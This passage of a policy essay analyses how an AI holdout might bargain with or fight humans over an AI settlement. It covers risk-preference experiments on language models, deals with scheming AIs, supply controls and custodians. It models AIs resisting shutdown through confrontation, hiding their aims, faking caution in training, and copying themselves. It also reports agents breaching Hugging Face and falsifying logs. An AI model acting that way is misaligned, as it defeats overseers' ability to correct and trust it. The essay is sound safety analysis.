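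The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that more resources and freedom help with almost any goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that shutdown would thwart almost any aim a superintelligent AI might have. It also says such an AI could hack critical systems or steal sensitive information to gain bargaining leverage, which suggests an actor that expects to bargain. The article cites Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

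How far ahead an AI looks also matters. In the models of *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an AI may gain from eliminating human control if it cares enough about the distant future, but a short-sighted AI does not, even if it faces a considerable risk of shutdown.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an AI gains 1 each year it operates, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that humans shut it down for good. If it values next year 99 percent as much as this one, its future is worth about 50. If nobody could shut the AI down, its future would be worth 100. Ignoring any losses from the fighting itself, the AI gains from a confrontation if its chance of winning is above 50 percent. An AI that values next year only half as much as this one would need a 99 percent chance.

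But if humans could credibly reduce the risk of shutdown to 0.1 percent a year, the far-sighted AI would need a 91 percent chance of winning to justify confrontation. It wants a secure future, and confrontation is only one way to get it. In Stedman's terms, this is a security demand that others may be able to meet.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to avoid the conflict. An AI could therefore try to destroy its opponents without having total aims, much like the frightened factions in Fearon and Laitin's model. Salib and Goldstein think that letting AIs make contracts and hold property could change these incentives, while a right not to suffer needless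 harm would do little to change them.

Disagreement about who would win could also prevent a bargain. Goldstein expects some people to assume that AIs could never be serious opponents and to put the human chance of victory at 100 percent. In the earlier calculation, a human coalition that believed this would demand 90 percent of the total. An AI that thought the odds were even would demand 40 percent, so no division could satisfy both. Benchmark scores would not settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of winning a war.

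If war came, the two sides might also struggle to keep it limited. Human enemies sometimes stop at a coastline or avoid using nuclear weapons because each expects the other to recognise the same boundary. AIs may have no territory or civilians, which would leave fewer such boundaries. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that wages total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these payoffs, each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

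This disagreement resembles an older one about human wars. The political scientist David Lake told IGCC, a University of California research institute on conflict, that scholars used to explain war by what leaders wanted, with Hitler as an obvious example. They now tend to treat it as a failure of bargaining. Goldstein takes the newer approach and largely sets aside individual leaders' motives. That makes sense when nobody knows what a future AI will want, but his model therefore can't rule out an AI that wants everything.

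The case for treating an AI holdout as greedy is strongest while the AI could still lose, because a party that can win while losing almost nothing has little reason to bargain. Goldstein leaves out AIs dramatically stronger than humans for this reason. He partly agrees with a commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the online post that introduced his paper, who objects that one can't negotiate with a hurricane and compares humans facing a vastly superior AI to ants.

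### Experiments on current language models

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured how nine language models choose between safe and risky options, using gambles with two equally likely outcomes. In the basic version, a model chose between a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model should switch to the certain payment when it reaches about 10 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral because the certain payment rose one token at a time.

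Most of the leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. This makes the results less worrying, since a cautious holdout would accept a smaller settlement than a risk-neutral one. When the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting about 8 percent less than the average in return for certainty. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, that discount rose from 10 to 24 percent.

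One scenario was closer to a settlement over AI. An AI system could make a guaranteed number of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on an even chance of 80 or 10, for an average of 45. In the replies that Mikaelson and colleagues print, Claude Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34. Opus 5 wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If that was the real reason, its choice reflects a lack of interest in autonomy rather than a dislike of risk, and the test doesn't distinguish between them.

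These preferences also look fragile. Opus 5's switching point moved by almost a token across most rewordings of the question, while those of the other three models in that test hardly moved. The paper's figures show this, although its text describes Opus 5 as the most stable. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused the autonomy question 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the certain option came first.

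The steadiness of the other models may not reflect a deeper preference either. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models just calculate the average payoffs and choose the option with the higher one. Among replies that chose that option, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. A model that treats a question about its own autonomy as arithmetic might behave very differently if it could really gain autonomy.

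In another study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different average returns and levels of risk. All twelve were risk-averse, but the most cautious was almost four times as risk-averse as the least cautious. By their estimates, the most cautious model would choose a portfolio with an average return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 over one with an average return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 40, while the least cautious would choose the riskier one.

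The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Buchanan and Foster tested mostly older or smaller models, limited each answer to a single letter, and asked only about investing. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that models gave their most cautious answers to an investment question, perhaps because they learn standard investment advice in training.

Researchers disagree about whether such choices add up to a system of values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that language models have coherent values and don't just repeat biases in their training data. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' rankings were mostly consistent, but that adding a third, worse option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the first two to the other. This effect matters most when a model is nearly indifferent, as a holdout might be when deciding whether to accept an offer.

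Other experiments test bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The dictator game is the same except that the other player can't refuse. A player that takes whatever it can get away with should offer more in the ultimatum game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of ten models did. Four of the ten were consistently more generous than humans.

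*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) also found some very generous offers, but the models' stated reasoning suggested concern that lower offers would be refused. A generous offer may therefore be a precaution rather than a sign of goodwill. According to a University of Chicago summary of the paper (2026), the models usually offered more to humans than to other language models, and they kept a larger share for themselves when dividing $10,000 than when dividing $10. If that share also grew at much higher stakes, a model that seemed fair in a small test might drive a harder bargain over a settlement.

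Few experiments have offered models an actual deal. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) proposed paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves, reasoning that early ones might have little chance of escaping and would prefer a reward. In a later test, reported in *Xodarap's Shortform*, researchers offered ten models a cash bounty for reporting their own misalignment. Every model declined in all five runs and described itself as aligned.

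The models may have been telling the truth, as far as they could tell. They may also have had no use for money or doubted that anyone would pay. A misaligned model that expected punishment for confessing would have given the same answer, so the result is weak evidence of alignment. A funding proposal, *Using deals to find misalignment in current AI models*, would offer deals to models with known faults, for example by letting a model donate $100 for each fault it reveals. This is a better test because the researchers would already know which answers were true.

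None of these experiments provides much evidence about how an AI holdout would behave. The models had no realistic chance of seizing what they were dividing. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only gambles with even odds, while a settlement might depend on a small chance of an enormous gain. An AI that was hiding its aims could also choose cautiously in a test and gamble when it mattered. Even an honest system might behave differently as the stakes grew. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* points out that developers can afford to train caution only on small gambles, but would need that caution to hold when the stakes are astronomical.

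### States and companies as holdouts

A state or company that controls advanced AI could also have any of these aims. Many rulers have wanted to dominate others, so dominance may be a more familiar danger in a state than in an AI system. But a state or company depends on people who may not share its leader's aims. A board can dismiss a chief executive, voters can replace a government, and soldiers can overthrow their leader, as Pol Pot's did. Any of these changes could turn a total holdout into a limited one, although followers can also stop a leader from compromising.

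AI could weaken this check, because a ruler who relied on AI systems instead of soldiers and officials would need the consent of far fewer people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a stable global totalitarian regime as a separate danger from an AI takeover. Such a regime might keep the same aims for much longer than the movements Stedman studied did.

An AI system can change type too. Buchanan and Foster retrained one openly available model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified. Retraining an AI is a little like replacing a leader and all the followers at once, but only someone who still controls the AI can retrain it. Others might have to treat an AI that has already broken away as having fixed aims.

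Copies of the same AI may not act as a single party. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers two possibilities. If the copies care as much about payments to one another as to themselves, paying one could satisfy them all. If they don't care about one another at all, the coalition would have to pay each one, and a copy it missed could rebel even if the others kept the agreement.

### When would a holdout be a spoiler?

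Under Stedman's definition, an AI holdout is a spoiler only if it uses violence to undermine a settlement that at least two other parties have publicly committed to. An AI that refuses to join but leaves the others alone is not a spoiler. A company that signs and then secretly trains a forbidden system has broken the agreement, but it is not a spoiler either.

Goldstein thinks AIs could fight humans without having a state of their own, in something like a civil war, the setting Stedman had in mind. But an AI might also gain control by stealing information, manipulating officials or copying itself onto other computers. A cyberattack that cuts off a hospital's power could reasonably count as violence, but stealing a document could not. The requirement of violence is useful in civil wars, but in a settlement over AI, the most dangerous breach might involve no violence until the holdout was already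 too strong to stop.

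## Which strategies carry over to a settlement over AI-enabled abundance?

Inducement is the easiest of Stedman's strategies to apply to an AI system, as long as the system is still weak enough to need a deal. Training could partly replace socialization, though nobody knows how reliably. Going ahead without the holdout looks harder than it was in Cambodia, because an AI developer that holds out can grow stronger in the meantime. Every strategy also needs a custodian, and as of the end of 2026 nobody can fill that role.

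### Paying an AI while it is weak

The best-known proposal for paying AI systems is *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. A schemer is an AI that secretly works against its developers. The proposal describes a hypothetical company in March 2028 whose AI has taken over software engineering and is about ten times as productive as the engineers it replaced. The safety team has no idea whether this AI, or an early version of its successor, is scheming. The company could offer to pay any schemer that reveals itself and helps guard against more dangerous AIs built later.

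In his linkpost to *Making deals with early schemers*, Shlegeris concedes that an AI able to take over would probably reject a deal. But a weaker AI might have no better option, much like RENAMO after South Africa stopped supporting it.

The share that humans must promise an AI to keep it from fighting rises quickly with the AI's strength. Suppose a risk-neutral AI sees a 50 percent chance that humans will keep their promise, and fighting does it no harm. If it has a 2 percent chance of taking everything by fighting, it will accept a promise of 4 percent of the total. If its chance is 20 percent, it needs a promise of 40 percent, and if its chance is 50 percent, it needs a promise of everything.

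A weak AI may also stay quiet and hope that a stronger successor will share its aims. If it thinks this is 50 percent likely, and that such a successor would have a 40 percent chance of taking over, staying quiet has an expected value of 20 percent of the total. If it only half believes the developer's promises, the developer would have to promise it 40 percent to match that. The developer might be able to offer less if it trained the successor differently, because the early AI would then have less reason to expect the successor to share its aims.

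One reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that a scheming AI with bounded wants, or one that values each extra unit of resources less than the last, would settle for a tiny fraction of the universe's resources. The reader therefore thinks the case for credible offers is extremely strong. A developer can't know in advance which kind of AI it has, but a small offer gives up little and may win over the AIs that are easy to satisfy, though the rest would stay hidden.

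None of this requires AIs to have feelings. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only have to act as if they can make deals. She adds that if their welfare matters morally, that would be another reason to give them some of what they want.

### Making a promise that an AI can believe

The commitment problem in these deals is unusually one-sided. A rebel leader can send scouts to check whether the government is moving troops, but an AI sees mostly what its developer shows it. Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, writes that AIs are in a very vulnerable position when they try to work out what is true. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* adds that people routinely lie to AIs to test them. An AI could therefore reasonably mistake a real offer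 for another test.

Finnveden proposes that AI companies adopt a policy stating when they intend to be honest with AIs. Forethought has drafted one and wants companies to adopt such policies early. Forethought acknowledges that a policy works only if the AI believes the company has really adopted it.

Finnveden also suggests choosing a string of text and never lying to an AI in any conversation that contains it. In the discussion of *Being honest with AIs*, one reader objects that a single defector could ruin the signal, and that millions of people would be tempted to try. Finnveden replies that companies could filter the string out of messages from the public. That would stop most pranksters, but not someone who had stolen the model or an employee who thought one lie was justified.

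Another reader objects that an AI effectively cannot consent to cooperate with its developers, because they choose its training data and shape its beliefs. This is a serious point about consent, but a deal can work without much trust if the AI's alternatives are bad enough. An AI that would be satisfied by a small payment and has a 2 percent chance of a successful rebellion gains from the deal if it thinks the developers are more than 2 percent likely to keep their promise.

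An outside guarantor could help, as British troops did in Rhodesia. *Making deals with early schemers* describes a chartered trust. A later proposal goes further, with an independent foundation whose staff would care about keeping promises to AIs. The AIs would mainly have to trust the foundation instead of the company. They could learn about the foundation from their training data, and would ideally have some legal recourse if the trustees betrayed them.

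Salib and Goldstein would use the courts more directly. With the property and contract rights they propose, humans and AIs could build cooperation through many small trades. Small trades have an advantage over a single grand bargain because a party that cheats on one gains little and loses all the later ones. But a court can't protect an AI from a legislature that repeals its rights, or protect humans from an AI that no longer needs the courts.

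*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding long-term promises where possible and starting with deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. This is difficult with an AI whose aims are greedy, for a reason familiar from Stedman's cases. Immediate payment in computing power or money might make the AI stronger and raise its demands, while delayed payment is safer for humans but harder for the AI to trust. So the best early payments are probably ones the AI values but can't use to fight, such as a donation to a cause it has chosen.

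Humans also have to trust the AI. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that honour is a product of human evolution and that training is very unlikely to produce the same trait by chance. It adds that even some human cultures don't expect people to keep deals with strangers.

The argument is strongest against a settlement that relies on a powerful AI's restraint for decades. It matters much less if the AI has to deliver first. If an AI confesses to something or points out a hidden flaw, the company can check the information before giving the AI anything in return. The deal then depends only on whether the company keeps its word.

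### Other sources of reward, and growing demands

UNITA could turn down inducements partly because it had diamonds, and an AI might also find other sources of reward. A rival company or state could promise it more, or the AI could take what it wants. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The incident shows that developers can't assume they control everything an AI can reach, though it doesn't show that the agents wanted resources for themselves.

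Companies would therefore have to agree on what they offer AIs, and keep their systems secure enough that theft is a poor alternative. None of the published proposals above is such an agreement.

The custodian must also stop demands from growing. Ajello could pay for RENAMO's offices and still refuse to pay for an end to threats. A developer could likewise pay for verified help, at prices announced in advance, but never for a promise to stop doing harm. Otherwise an AI could profit by creating a danger and offering to remove it.

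For a state or company, the natural inducement is a guaranteed share of the wealth, as in Drexler's picture of abundance. Drexler doesn't explain how anyone would pay it, so the mechanics here are inferred. A permanent share wouldn't lose leverage over time, as Ajello's fund did as its money ran out. Suppose a holdout receives 1 every year and values each year's payment at 95 percent of the previous year's. Its future payments are then always worth 19. If it could gain one extra payment by threatening to leave, a 6 percent chance of losing all future payments would be enough to deter it in any year.

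Paying a holdout to cooperate works only if the payer can stop the payments and the holdout can't seize them. It also doesn't stop the payer from cheating. If one company controls the most capable AI, every other party's share depends on that company keeping its promise. The parties could perhaps hold stakes in one another's AI businesses under the laws of several countries, but a government with a decisive lead could ignore those claims.

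### Norms for companies and states

Socialization needs norms and penalties, and some norms now exist for AI companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign.

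The accord is a single page and has no legal force. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and give a committee of independent directors responsibility for the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

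The signatories have at least kept meeting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, has since resigned as its chief executive, but the company still took part.

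A French-led declaration covers more companies and several governments. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Canada, Japan, Norway and the Netherlands among the governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promised to share more information and give early warning of serious incidents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content, but said the declaration would never work without regulators to follow it up.

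Cambodia supports his doubt, since the UN mission there had ambitious human rights norms but rarely punished anyone for breaking them. Enforcement of the AI agreements is even weaker. A company that fails its audit may be embarrassed, but nobody has said it will lose chips, contracts or permission to train its next model. Still, a custodian that arrived later would find it easier to enforce a standard the companies had already accepted than to invent one during a crisis.

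These norms also cover only safe development, which is just part of what a settlement would need. None of the signatories has promised to share the wealth from AI or to give up trying to get ahead of everyone else.

### Training an AI to want less

An AI's developer can try to change its preferences directly through training, whereas no custodian could make Savimbi value a ministry more than the presidency. For a settlement, the most relevant change would be to make AIs risk-averse, which is the idea behind Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*. Buchanan and Foster's results with a retrained model suggest that this is feasible, at least for investment choices.

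The next table shows how much this could help. It uses the earlier example, in which the AI has an even chance of winning and values fighting at 0.4, and adds doubt about whether humans will keep their promise.

| AI's confidence in the promise | Share needed by a risk-neutral AI | Share needed by an AI with square-root value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 16% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 67% | 44% |
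| 40% | 100% | 100% |

A risk-neutral coalition would give up at most 60 percent. A deal is therefore possible only if an AI that hasn't been trained to be cautious is at least about 67 percent confident in the promise, compared with about 52 percent for a cautious AI. Caution greatly reduces the share the coalition must offer when trust is high, but hardly reduces it when trust is low, because a cautious AI is also wary of a promise that may be worthless.

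*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* raises the main doubt, which is whether an AI that learned caution on small gambles would stay cautious when choosing between a modest payment and control of the world. An AI might also fake caution in training. The best evidence would come from choices it made when it believed nobody was checking, but those conditions are hard to arrange and get harder as AIs become better at recognising tests.

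Training could make war more likely if the coalition trusted it too much. Suppose the coalition is 60 percent sure that its training produced an AI with square-root value. If the training failed, the AI is still risk-neutral. An offer of 40 percent satisfies either kind of AI and leaves the coalition with 0.6. An offer of 16 percent leaves the coalition with 0.84 if the training worked, but leads to a war worth 0.4 to the coalition if it didn't. The low offer is worth about 0.66 on average, so a risk-neutral coalition would make it and accept a 40 percent chance of war.

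In this example, if war is only moderately bad, the low offer is better whenever the coalition is more than about 45 percent confident in the training. If the coalition puts the value of war at −2, because losing could mean extinction, it should make the low offer only if it is more than about 92 percent confident.

Training also makes inducement harder. A company could promise an AI a reward, get its help, and then train it to stop wanting the reward. The reward is meant to get the AI to reveal its aims, but an AI that expects to be retrained in this way has less reason to do so. As a possible remedy, the company could promise to keep an unaltered copy of any AI that reveals its aims and reward that copy later. The trust or foundation would have to make sure the company kept this promise.

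### Going ahead without the holdout

In Cambodia, the departing-train strategy worked partly because the Khmer Rouge's former patrons stopped protecting it. An AI developer's closest equivalents to patrons are its suppliers of chips and electricity. Nobody has designed a settlement around this comparison, but governments already use the chip supply as leverage.

In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, the UK and India, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They agreed to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the European Commission and the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking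 machines, were expected to join soon afterwards. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading chips, was not among the ten.

The United States also tightened its own rules that week to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* says sellers now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Singapore had signed the supply chain declaration days before.

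The exemption is the weak point of the comparison. These measures show that suppliers can act together against a rival country, but a settlement would need them to cut off any holdout, including an American company. That company's patron would be the American government, which would have to drop it as China dropped the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia.

Electricity is a more local source of leverage, because a government can disconnect a data centre on its own territory but can rarely disconnect one abroad. If an AI had copied itself onto thousands of ordinary computers, a government would have no single supplier to pressure.

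A patron's leverage also weakens as the holdout finds substitutes. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Chinese firms are ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy with a licence, because they are trying to build their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind, but he was defending the restrictions and had a reason to say so.

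The holdout may also be able to withhold goods from the other parties. China controls exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. It has suspended its ban on selling them to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The Khmer Rouge had no such leverage over the countries that ran the peace process, though it could annoy its neighbours by selling its gems elsewhere.

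The biggest difference is how time affects a party that stays outside the settlement. The Khmer Rouge grew weaker while Cambodia's peace process went ahead without it, but an AI developer outside a settlement could keep training better systems and earn the money to pay for them.

Suppose the members of a settlement freeze the computing power they use for training, and a holdout starts with a tenth as much. If it doubles its computing power every six months, it will catch up in about 20 months. If its former suppliers lengthen the doubling time to two years, it will need more than six and a half years. Better algorithms could shorten either period.

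If the members keep growing at the same rate as the holdout, the holdout never catches up. But then the settlement has not slowed the race, and the members may start to fear one another. The departing-train strategy therefore needs either very effective control of supplies or members that stay ahead without racing among themselves. Akashi did not face this choice, because speeding up an election does not make it more dangerous.

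The members would also need protection, especially against cyberattacks on their power grids and data centres. As in Rwanda, excluding a dangerous party without protecting the members could be worse than not excluding it.

Threatening to abandon the settlement would usually help the holdout. If the members followed through, they would stop inspecting one another and the controls on chips might lapse, leaving the holdout free to seek sole control. Such a threat could move a company that badly wanted its share, as it moved Habyarimana, but a company that wanted the settlement gone would welcome it. Threatening to stop only the holdout's payments would be much safer, because the other members would lose nothing.

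Force is useful only in narrow cases. A coalition could seize or destroy a large data centre before the AI inside it had spread, but attacking one that belongs to a nuclear power might start the war the settlement was meant to prevent. A standing threat to delete any misaligned AI would also discourage AIs from revealing themselves, so the coalition would have to promise not to delete those that come forward.

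### Who would be the custodian?

The US government passes only part of Walter's test for a credible guarantor. It can punish cheating, because it regulates most of the leading AI companies and influences the supply of chips, but it is also a competitor. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the task force that met the accord's signatories works under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and is meant to keep America in the lead. A settlement in which everyone gives up seeking sole control could hardly rely on the US government alone.

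The UN oversaw most of the agreements Stedman studied. China wants it to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, but the United States does not. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that his country opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. Without American consent, a UN custodian would have few means of enforcing a settlement.

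The two governments could also act together, a bit like the Core Group that backed the UN in Cambodia. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) says they held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade consultations. The same month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In mid-November, VOA reported that the channel was not yet working and that officials still relied mostly on direct contact.

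Bessent said the two presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, again within the trade talks.

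Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first require each country to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

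A working channel would still be worth having because it could keep one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack. Similar mistakes have restarted civil wars. But a warning channel provides no way to determine who has broken an agreement or to punish them. It also depends on a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks on AI.

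A trust or foundation for deals with AI systems is the only custodian that could start without a treaty. A single company could fund it and begin with small payments. It would protect AIs from a company's broken promises, but it would have no power over states and would not protect the world from a holdout.

### The conditions at the end of 2026

The last column of the table separates conditions taken from published proposals from those inferred from the civil wars.

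| Strategy | What it would need | Does the condition hold? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducing an AI system | The AI is too weak to expect to win | Probably, for now | Published proposal |
| Inducing an AI system | The AI can believe the promise | Not yet, though draft honesty policies exist | Published proposal |
| Inducing an AI system | It can't get more elsewhere | Doubtful, since AI agents have already broken into outside systems | Inference |
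| Inducing a state or company | A share that the strongest party can't later cancel | No | Inference |
| Socializing states and companies | Shared norms, with penalties for breaking them | Some safety norms, but no agreed penalties | Inference |
| Training an AI to be cautious | Caution learned at low stakes holds at very high ones | Unknown | Published proposal |
| Departing train | Suppliers cut off any holdout, including an ally | No, current controls mainly target China | Inference |
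| Departing train | The holdout doesn't gain from delay | No, unless supplies are tightly controlled | Inference |
| Withdrawal | Every holdout wants the settlement to survive | Nobody could safely assume so | Inference |
| Force | The AI is still in a place the coalition can reach without starting a wider war | Only in some cases | Inference |
| All of them | A custodian that the parties trust and that can punish cheating | No | Inference |
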